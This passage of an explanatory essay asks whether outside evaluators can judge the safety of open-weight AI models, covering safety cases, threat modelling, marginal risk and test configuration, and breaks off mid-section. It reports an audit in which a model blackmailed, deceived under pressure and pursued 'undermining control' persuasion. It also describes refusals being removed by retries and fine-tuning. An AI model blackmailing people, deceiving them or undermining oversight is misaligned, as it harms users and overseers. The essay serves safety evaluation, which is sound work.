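# Can third parties alone evaluate the safety of a released open-weight model?

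## What an open-weight release gives outside evaluators, and what a safety case would add

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Amazon, OpenAI and DeepSeek have released models this way. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model.

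Developers who release a model's weights rarely publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. That leaves third-party evaluators to judge whether the model is safe. They need no permission to test a model they have downloaded, but it is less obvious how much they can establish without the developer's help.

### What a download allows

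The weights are a large file. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models has 116.8 billion parameters, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and its 60.8 GiB file fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 GB of memory. Newer releases can be far bigger. Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December for customers to run on their own hardware or customize with their own data, has 1.1 trillion parameters. TrustList's directory entry *Ergo* lists the download at 626 GB to 2.22 TB, depending on numerical precision. Even the smallest version would fill eight 80 GB processors, so a university group can store Ergo on a cheap disk but will probably have to rent a machine to run it.

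*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight from open-source release because developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so nobody outside can rebuild the model from scratch. An outside evaluator gets the finished model without the record of how the developer trained it or what the developer found when testing it.

A user of a hosted service sends text to the provider's computers and gets text back. The provider can log the exchange, block it, close the account or change the model at any time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A provider can do none of this to someone who runs the weights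 on their own machine. Their conversations stay on that machine, and the model stays the same for as long as they keep the file, so a colleague can rerun a test on the same model a year later.

Outside evaluators can also study how the model produces its answers. A model computes each answer through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and a researcher with the weights can record these and search them for patterns, such as the one that accompanies a refusal. Evaluators can also change the model, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or by editing its weights directly. The ability to change the model matters most for safety testing. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, explains that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs cannot assess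 the risk from modified copies.

Evaluators of closed models have to work around their lack of access to the weights. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure four hosted models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry and how often each complied with dangerous requests. They could test compliance directly. GPT-4o complied with half the requests, and OpenAI's o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. To measure knowledge, they needed versions without safeguards, which they could not get, so they substituted chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70 and 75 per cent on those. The two models therefore had similar knowledge but differed in how readily they complied with dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues judged that o1 looked safe to offer as a controlled service, provided OpenAI kept its weights secure.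 With an open-weight model, evaluators can remove the safeguards and measure the underlying knowledge directly.

Anyone can study an open-weight model, including people who want to misuse it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests for misuse are reassuring only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. One way to ensure this is to give evaluators model versions or tools that attackers lack, but once the weights are public, attackers are "on essentially the same footing as the evaluators".

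### Which safeguards survive the download

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, mainly by training the model to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards operate outside the weights and consist of input and output filters, account monitoring, and bans.

System-level safeguards stay on the developer's servers when the weights are released. OpenAI warns that some businesses using gpt-oss will have to add their own protections to match those around its hosted products. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps honest companies that build on the model but doesn't stop a hostile user, because anyone who runs the model can leave the filter out.

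An open-weight release includes the model's refusal training, but users can easily get around it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks in 2026 tests, and that testers got past the refusals by trying the same task again a few times. Fine-tuning removes refusals more thoroughly. A few dozen training examples are enough to undo current safety fine-tuning in minutes, including methods that researchers designed to resist tampering.

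A sturdier approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to unlock. The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found filtering more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. But filtering does not always work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the share of several biological datasets, yet Casper and colleagues cite that study as a case where filtering proved ineffective. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence of safety until somebody tests whether the filtering worked.

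A developer cannot fix any of this after release. gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot patch or recall those copies.

### What a safety case contains

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, breaks this into three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* adds that the argument holds for a particular training or deployment context. This is a difficulty for open-weight models, because anyone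 who downloads the weights can choose how to train and deploy them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which summarizes *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), gives a worked example. The claim is that deploying a certain model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The writer first divides that risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest scenarios need testing, on the reasoning that a model that fails at these will very likely fail at harder ones. The writer then picks practice hacking exercises to represent each scenario and justifies the choice with expert opinion or baseline experiments. Finally, the writer presents the test results and reasons to believe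 that the tests drew out what the model can do. Critics can then challenge a particular step, which they could not do with only a table of failed exercises. They might argue that the exercises are unlike real infrastructure or that the testers gave up too early.

That template uses an inability argument, one of four types described in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), if the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, a control argument relies on restrictions such as monitoring and filters. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model's own conduct, including its resistance to jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer what it would otherwise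 refuse.

Publishing the weights undermines arguments from control and from trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues list secured weights as a prerequisite for both, because a downloader can run the model without a monitor and retrain it until it no longer refuses. A developer's argument that safeguards prevent harm therefore covers only the copy on its own servers. An argument from deference would require an AI adviser that people had good reason to trust, and that adviser would have to judge every altered copy safe too.

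The remaining argument is inability, which Clymer and colleagues frame so that it can still hold after release. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists what users could attempt if the model were open to all. It devises safe stand-in tasks, fine-tunes the model to perform them, and finds that the model still fails. The argument also needs two premises that are harder to support. The red team has to be competitive with real attackers at thinking up strategies, and the model has to stay incapable for as long as people use it. The developer of a closed model can support the second premise by watching for better techniques and withdrawing the model if one appears. Public weights cannot be withdrawn, so the developer has to show at release that the margin of safety is wide enough to allow for future improvements in technique.

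That margin shrinks as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results near the danger threshold, and that the case must then rely more on safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats inability as the argument for early systems and expects other arguments to replace it. This is a problem for open-weight models, because release has already undermined those other arguments. The problem is also close, since in the Institute's cyber tests the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

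### What developers publish, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI came fairly close to a public inability argument with gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that the result stayed below the "High" threshold of its own risk policy. It also argued that the release added little, because on most of the biological tests at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned version. Outsiders can dispute either claim, but they cannot inspect the fine-tuned versions, which OpenAI did not release. The company also ran the tests on a near-final checkpoint rather than on the exact weights it published. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running such tests before release.

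An open-weight release usually comes with a model card, a page of documentation in the repository. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hugging Face platform. Of these, 498 had a card, 376 had some safety-specific fields and 106 had an acceptable use policy. The safety sections often only warned that the model might produce harmful content, with no test protocol, observed failures or account of the conditions under which safety breaks down. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, though this comparison rests on keyword counts, which are coarse and if anything overstate the documentation, since a card can mention bioweapons without reporting a single test. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct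 safety case for a frontier system. A partial one would still give outsiders something to examine.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, assigns third-party assessment three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing whether they measure what they should, or tracing the reasoning from results to the decision to release. These checks all depend on the developer's documents. For instance, rerunning a test requires a near-identical model, which an open-weight release supplies, and the original prompts and scoring rules. If the developer has published only a disclaimer, outsiders have no test to rerun and no reasoning to check, and they cannot tell from the weights whether the developer reasoned badly or never tested at all.

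Supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or staff a developer lacks, happens only if the developer invites them. Robustness work, in which assessors use methods they choose, including attacks, is the function outsiders can still perform without the developer, and open weights make it easier. But this work ordinarily tests a safety claim the developer has made. If the developer hasn't made one, the evaluator has to write the claim before testing it.

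Several kinds of evaluator do this work. Government institutes test models. In July 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. Non-profits such as METR and FAR.AI design test suites and publish methods that others can adopt. Universities research the underlying techniques, as Oxford did with data filtering. Security firms have professional hackers who can judge whether a model's hacking would work outside a test. Rival laboratories have the hardware and a commercial motive. Amazon, for example, ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and other competitors through capability benchmarks to show how Ergo compared.

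### Why a success and a failure do not weigh the same

One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can do something harmful. Showing that it cannot requires ruling out every prompt, tool and fine-tuning run that anyone might try, and each unsuccessful attempt rules out only one of them. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but never an upper one.

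Their example is a test called CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a class of memory flaws. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a different harness, the software that supplies its tasks and tools and returns the results. The model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The weights had not changed, so the first result was far below the limit of what the model could do.

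Repeated attempts with one attack give evidence only about that attack on similar requests. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If the attack's true success rate were 1 per cent, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But an attacker with a copy of the model can keep trying in private, and at a success rate of half a per cent, a thousand attempts would still yield about five successes.

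A model that solves a practice exercise has shown only that it can solve exercises of that kind, and Barnett and Thiergart caution that nobody knows how well this skill carries over to real targets. They also concede that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities people can draw out of a model, rather than all its latent capabilities.

Clymer and colleagues argue that a dangerous-capability test can be strong evidence of safety when the model falls far short. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which no new harness would make a competent hacker. This conflicts less than it seems to with Barnett and Thiergart's objection, which applies most strongly to models close to the threshold for dangerous capability, where a better prompt or a week of fine-tuning could push them past it. How much an evaluator can conclude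 from a model's failure therefore depends on how far below the threshold it fell, and if the developer hasn't set a threshold, the evaluator must set one first.

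## Deciding which risks to test and what to compare the model with

Nobody can test whether a model is safe in general, because the same model might be useless to a teenager with a free weekend but valuable to a criminal group with a year and rented servers. Evaluators can test a safety claim once they specify who the attacker is, the attacker's skill and budget, what harm the attacker wants to cause, how the attacker can change the model, and what result would be worrying.

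The claim "the model poses no cyber risk", for example, could become "given $1,000 and a month, a programmer with no security training cannot break into a simulated office network using a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests". Testers can check the second claim, and critics can object to a specific part of it, perhaps by pointing out that criminals would spend more than $1,000.

### Describing the attacker

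In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that assessments of AI misuse routinely describe the attacker only vaguely. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has tiers based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity, so that evaluators who write "low-skilled" mean the same thing.

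Zhang wants evaluators to commit to a description of the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise an evaluator who gets an alarming result can dismiss it by deciding that the attacker was unrealistic.

The choice of attacker also affects the choice of method. Evaluators mostly use automated tests, expert red teams and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with or without the model's help. An automated test doesn't involve an attacker, so a high score matters only if a real attacker would know what to ask and could act on the answer. A red team of specialists stands in for a skilled attacker and may overlook where a beginner would get stuck. An uplift trial measures those difficulties directly, but its result applies only to people like the participants.

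A model's risk can look acceptable for one kind of attacker but not for another. Zhang cites Anthropic's February 2026 admission that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A finding about untrained individuals would not have settled whether the model could help such programs.

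With open weights, evaluators also have to decide whether the attacker has the resources to run and alter the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But it also points out that one person can modify a model and pass the result to many others. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An evaluator testing what a beginner could do should therefore provide a copy whose refusals someone else has already removed, since whether the beginner could remove them is a less important question.

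### Choosing the harm

According to Zhang, nearly all the safety policies that leading developers had published by April 2026 set thresholds for two kinds of misuse: hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are sensible places to start because the possible damage is so large, but an evaluator who tested only for them would miss other harms that open weights make easier. For example, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

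Some harms can occur without an attacker. A company might accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary business data. Tse and colleagues list this among the accident risks of open weights, along with flaws in a popular model that spread to every product built on it.

Evaluators disagree about whether to test for misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its users did not intend. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. That is reasonable for judging whether to publish, but a model that deceives its users would be a problem for a hospital however the hospital obtained it. Evaluators should decide whose decision a test will inform before they exclude a harm.

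### Setting a threshold without the developer

Many large developers publish policies on what they will do if a model reaches certain capability thresholds. For example, a company might restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and might not release it publicly if it crosses a higher one. An outside evaluator can use one of these thresholds when testing a model whose developer has set none.

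A borrowed threshold is probably too lenient for an open-weight model, though. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need more cautious thresholds, because the developer of a closed model can use filters and account checks to stop some misuse. Developers also can't restrict a model to verified users once its weights are public, so a score that calls for this restriction in a closed model should count as a reason against open release.

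Evaluators have to judge how much more cautious to be. Tse and colleagues found no published thresholds designed for open-weight models. They borrow theirs from an earlier framework, which separates "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from "yellow lines", which give early warning. They suggest setting the margin of safety by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. When considering where the model will be used, the evaluator should assume that nobody monitors the attacker's copy. Society's ability to withstand harm can change what a score means. For example, a model that exploits known software flaws is less dangerous where organizations install security updates within days than where they take months.

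Governments have so far given outside evaluators little help. Zhang finds that governments have mostly required developers to disclose their practices, without prescribing technical measures. The US government has a voluntary review programme for AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Even an invited reviewer may have no say over the threshold a model is tested against. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, it examined whether the method could show the model reaching OpenAI's own "High" level, and did not assess the merits of releasing the weights.

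In practice, then, the evaluator sets the threshold for how much risk the public should accept. The public didn't choose the evaluator to make that decision, so it is best to publish the raw result separately from the verdict. Readers who would set a different threshold can then reach their own verdict from the same result.

### Measuring marginal risk

Another approach is to ask how much the model adds to the risk that already exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international expert review, describes a broad consensus that people should judge openness by this marginal risk. It defines the term as the extent to which a release would increase or decrease a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. Put as a subtraction:

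marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The second term depends on what attackers could otherwise use. Suppose 20 per cent of beginners can complete a practice task with a search engine, 50 per cent with the best existing open-weight model, and 54 per cent with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by 34 percentage points compared with the search engine, but by only 4 compared with the existing model. Both figures are correct, but a report that gave only one would mislead readers.

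The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point defines uplift as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. This baseline suits a study of whether AI helps terrorists at all. To judge a particular release, the evaluator also needs to know what previous open-weight models could do with their refusals removed.

When evaluators use a closed model as the baseline, the useful comparison is with what an attacker could actually get out of it, since the attacker has to get past its safeguards and may lose the account. If evaluators compared only capability with the best closed model, almost any open-weight release would appear to add nothing. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was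 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The US agency NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, concluded that the difference in weapons risk between jailbreaking future closed models and altering open ones was still unclear, and that it might depend on the model's size and type and the attacker's expertise.

Evaluators have good reason to measure marginal risk. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and deprives researchers and defenders of a tool they could have used. A comparison is also less sensitive to some testing errors. If a practice task is unrealistically hard, both models will score too low, but the evaluator may still learn which is more capable. The comparison is fair only if testers put equal effort into both models. If they spent a month trying to get results from the new model and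 an afternoon on the old one, the new model would look more dangerous than it is.

The main objection to comparing a new model with existing ones is that the baseline keeps rising. Suppose evaluators accept any model that raises beginners' scores by less than 5 points over its predecessor. Ten successive releases could each add 4 points and pass, yet together raise those scores from 50 to 90 per cent. Something close to this may already have happened in biology. In one set of test results that Zhang describes, the leading open and closed models of 2025 scored close together on practical laboratory knowledge, and the best of them came within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance. A new model could match the best of these, and so add almost nothing, while performing about as well as an expert on that test.

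A marginal comparison can also go out of date in the other direction. An evaluator might find that an open-weight model gives no more help than a jailbroken closed one. If the closed model's developer then blocks the jailbreak, the open-weight model becomes the easier source of help, even though it hasn't changed. More fundamentally, Zhang notes that comparisons need a shared baseline and evaluators often struggle to agree on one.

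Hacking risk is even harder to assess because defenders use the same models. A model that finds software flaws can help an attacker break in or help the software's owner fix the flaws first. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers benefiting more, at least in the short term. A test of the model's hacking skill cannot show which side will benefit more, because that depends on how quickly each side puts the model to use.

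The best response to the rising baseline is to keep one comparison fixed. An evaluator can compare every new model with the same search-engine group, or with the open-weight models available on a chosen date, and also set an absolute limit on risk that applies regardless of how the model compares. The fixed comparison shows how much risk has built up over time, while a comparison with the latest models shows how much of it comes from this release.

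Özcan and colleagues would instead put the burden of proof on the developer, with access to a model widening in tiers as its developer demonstrates that this is safe. A model with no safety evidence could pass a marginal test by resembling the last release, but under their proposal the lack of evidence would itself be a reason to restrict access. The proposal can't help once the weights are public, but defenders can still use a marginal comparison to find out whether they face anything new. The evaluator has to compare the model with the alternatives that existed just before its release, or the model will become part of its own baseline.

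### What developers and auditors have tested

Few developers test open-weight models in a way that accounts for how people can alter them. In the RAND report *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing practices were largely built for closed models and overlook the distinct risks of public weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4). They also reviewed the evaluations of 37 model families released from January 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

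The review examined testing practices, so it doesn't establish whether any model family is safe or dangerous, including the one that met all four criteria. It does show that an outside evaluator can rarely begin by checking a developer's work.

Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026) is an example of testing by someone outside the developer. Agarwal tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, for misalignment, awareness, honesty, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks, dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses), and whether it refused the right requests. The audit was much wider than the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only hacking. A wide audit can reveal a problem nobody was looking for, but it leaves the auditor less time for each claim.

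Agarwal ran Kimi K3 in two ways. In the first, Moonshot hosted the model with its own filter active, and the model reasoned before answering. In the second, a different company hosted the official weights without such a filter, and Agarwal turned reasoning off. The second setup is closer to what a hostile user would choose, and such a user can rent this access without owning the hardware to run the model.

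The two arrangements differ in several ways, which limits what comparing them can prove. If the model answered more harmful requests in the second arrangement, the cause might be the missing filter, the lack of reasoning, or some difference in how the two companies ran the model. To measure the filter's effect, an auditor would have to change the filter while keeping the host and reasoning setting the same.

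The audit also ran the same tests on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro over the same period, so an update to a hosted model was less likely to skew the comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro is the most informative of the three for marginal risk because it was already available to download. The other two show how Kimi K3 compares with products whose developers can still add safeguards. Both arrangements used Kimi K3's official weights, so they represent a user who does not modify the model. Claims about users who retrain it would need a further test.

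### Three claims and what a test of each could show

The table below restates three concerns about a new open-weight model as claims. The first compares the model with an earlier one, the second sets an absolute limit, and the third is about an accident. The numbers are invented, and an evaluator would replace them with figures suited to the model and the harm.

| Claim | Test and worrying result | Strongest conclusion if the result is worrying | Strongest conclusion if it is not |
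|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with a month and no biology training get no more help from the new model than from the best earlier open-weight model, when neither refuses. | Assign people at random to one of the two models and give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Worrying result: the share who finish rises by 10 points or more. | "With the new model, 14 points more of our participants finished this task." | "Our trial could reliably detect a 10-point rise on this task, and we did not find one." |
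| A professional hacker with $10,000 and a month cannot fine-tune the model to exploit any of 20 known browser flaws. | Give a skilled team that budget and an isolated test machine. Worrying result: one working exploit. | "After $6,000 of fine-tuning, the model exploited this flaw." | "Our team found no working exploit with this budget and the methods we describe." |
| A company that fine-tunes the model on harmless customer-service records does not weaken its refusals. | Fine-tune copies on five such datasets and send each the same harmful requests before and after. Worrying result: the share it answers rises by more than 5 points. | "Training on this dataset raised the share of harmful requests answered from 8 to 31 per cent." | "None of these five datasets raised the share answered by more than 5 points on our requests." |

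Supporting the reassuring conclusion in the first row requires a large trial. Suppose 20 per cent of beginners finish the task with the earlier model. By the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent. With 50 in each group, it would have the same chance only if the true figure had risen to about 45 per cent. An evaluator who can run only the smaller trial could easily miss a 10-point rise, and should say so before recruiting anyone.

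## Setting the model up correctly before measuring it

A wrongly configured language model usually still answers questions and attempts tasks, but less well than it could. An evaluator who doesn't notice the error will report the poor result as the limit of the model's ability. Someone who downloads the weights has to make all the set-up choices, most of which the company behind a hosted model makes for its users.

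CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) documents most of these choices in an appendix. It is a useful template for outsiders, although even its checks would have missed some faults.

### The weights and their precision

Evaluators first need the right file. The download page for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones besides the official weights. A fine-tuned version might refuse less and a compressed one might be less capable, so a result for either may not hold for the official model. Evaluators can publish a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, so others can confirm they have the same file.

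UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 after Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 but before the company released the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. Their findings apply to the published weights only if these are the same weights they tested. An outsider can look for a mismatch by repeating some of the tasks on the published weights.

Compressed copies save memory by storing each weight less precisely, a process called quantization. GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters would take up about 1.5 TB at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. Between 1 and 2, the 8-bit format on GLM-5.3's page can represent only eight values, 0.125 apart, so it rounds 1.30 to 1.25. The 16-bit format has 128 values in the same range and rounds 1.30 to about 1.297. Real systems also store scaling factors that reduce the rounding error. Rounding one weight makes no noticeable difference, but rounding billions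 of them can change an answer, and in a long task one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. The official Kimi K3 weights that Agarwal tested were in a 4-bit format, so low precision does not always mean that somebody has degraded the model. A heavily compressed copy may even be the right one to test if the claim concerns an attacker with a single rented machine, as long as the evaluator doesn't present the copy's score as the full model's.

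### Whose servers run the model

Evaluators can use the developer's service, rent access from another company that hosts the weights, or run the weights themselves. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. It warned that Z.ai's service and other hosts might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards, because a host can add a filter or choose different default settings.

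In an audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal found large differences between the model on Moonshot's service and the official weights on another company's servers. In a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, it did so in 4 per cent of 100 trials on Moonshot's service and in 22 or 26 per cent on the other company's servers, depending on how Agarwal graded the answers. The score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 0.94 to 0.51. In a persuasion test, the model attempted persuasion on 7 per cent of requests in the "undermining control" category on Moonshot's service and 95 per cent on the other company's servers.

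Agarwal attributes the milder behaviour on Moonshot's service to both the filter and the model's reasoning, though the audit can't separate their effects. The audit does show that a figure for "Kimi K3" means little unless the evaluator also says how the model was run.

The refusal tests give stronger evidence about the filter. On Moonshot's service, Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 70 per cent of a set of harmless requests, against 4 per cent on the other host. Agarwal found that most of the harmless requests had come back with an empty response. A model normally writes a sentence or two when it refuses, which suggests that the filter had blocked these requests. Similarly, the provider of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the comparison models, blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions in a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and each blocked question counted as wrong. The model scored 26.4 per cent overall,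 about what random guessing would achieve with four options, but 65.1 per cent on the questions that were not blocked.

This is a small study by one author, and its exact figures need caution. The difference in blackmail rates is too large to be chance, even with 100 trials in each arrangement. But Agarwal describes all the audit's logs as public while acknowledging that Kimi K3's question-by-question answers on the two knowledge tests are missing. An appendix also lists 6,365 biology questions, exactly five times the number in the main text, without explanation. Agarwal used single exchanges without tools, so the results are of little use for judging how the choice of host affects long tasks such as hacking.

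Even evaluators who host the model themselves may depend on someone else's server for grading. Agarwal used an OpenAI model as a judge, and during the audit OpenAI revoked the access key for prohibited biological use. Agarwal searched the logs and found no answers that the revocation had cut short, but an evaluator who lost a grader halfway through might have to regrade everything with another.

### Prompt format and system prompt

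Developers train chat models on conversations with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The software that runs the model uses a file called the chat template, which normally comes with the weights, to format new conversations in the same way. With the wrong template, the model receives text unlike its training data and may ignore instructions or fail to stop. The model's requests to use a tool also follow a set format. If the harness doesn't recognize that format, the tool never runs, and the transcript can look as though the model failed.

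The evaluator also chooses the wording of each question and the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the conversation starts. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended system prompt. For mathematics questions, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

That is a large effect for three lines of formatting. In CAISI's results, the five models scored less than four points apart on each of the three mathematics tests, so leaving out the prompt could have moved GLM-5.2 from roughly level with the others to clearly last.

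CAISI doesn't explain why the prompt helped. Asking for an explanation may have led the model to work more carefully, in which case the lower score reflected worse mathematics. Or the labelled answer may have been easier for the grader to find, in which case the grader had been missing some correct solutions. Reading twenty of the answers marked wrong would probably show which explanation is right.

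### Whether reasoning is on

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Turning this reasoning off makes a model faster and cheaper to run but usually worse at hard problems, so a test of dangerous capability should normally use the highest reasoning setting, as CAISI's did.

Finding that setting can be difficult. The hosting company Cloudflare accepts "low" and "medium" as reasoning levels for GLM-5.2 but runs both as "high", and notes that Z.ai's own service does the same. An evaluator who compared "low" with "high" would find no difference and might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help the model. On Cloudflare, "none" turns GLM-5.2's reasoning off. But according to the *GLM-5.3* page, the newer model recognizes only "low", "high" and "max" and treats anything else as "max", so "none" could give it the maximum amount of reasoning.

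Other models use different switches. *How to disable thinking for different model?*, a thread on the forum for vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, advises that no single setting works for all of them. A switch can also work only partly. In *GLM-5.3 doesn't support enable_thinking=false*, a user on Hugging Face describes turning reasoning off in vLLM and still getting text such as "Let me think carefully" in the model's answer. That is one person's experience, but the fault would matter in a refusal test, because an automatic grader might count a long discussion of a harmful request as help even if the model then declined it.

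### How earlier reasoning gets back to the model

A language model doesn't retain its previous answers, so during a long task the harness resends the earlier messages, tool requests and results at every step. It may also include the model's earlier reasoning. If it doesn't, the record shows that the model ran a command ten steps ago but not why, and the model has to work out its plan again.

Z.ai's Chinese-language *Thinking mode* page, which describes the older GLM-4.7, tells programmers to send the model's reasoning back with each tool result and warns that changing or reordering it makes the model perform worse. The English *Thinking mode* page says that models before GLM-5.4 keep earlier reasoning by default on one of Z.ai's services but not on the other. FriendliAI also hosts GLM-5.2, and its *Control Reasoning* gives a default that discards earlier reasoning.

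| Model and where it runs | Default treatment of earlier reasoning |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, run from the download with Z.ai's chat template | Kept |
| Models before GLM-5.4, on Z.ai's coding service | Kept |
| Models before GLM-5.4, on Z.ai's standard service | Discarded |
| GLM-5.2, on FriendliAI | Discarded |

So two evaluators could use the same weights, leave every setting at its default, and still test the model under quite different conditions. Even where the default is to keep earlier reasoning, the harness has to send it back to the model. Losing that reasoning hardly matters for a single exam question, but it can severely affect a hacking exercise with hundreds of steps.

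### How a harness hid most of GLM-5.3's ability

Japan's AI Safety Institute had trouble with these settings when it tested GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the problems.

The institute's 2 October assessment of GLM-5.2 concluded that advanced exploit-writing ability had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3 in August, and others were reporting that it was much better at hacking, so the institute repeated the test on the new model.

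The institute used ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It then has to call a grading tool, which runs the code and awards up to 16 points based on what the code does. The institute gave the model one attempt at each flaw, with a limit of 300 exchanges.

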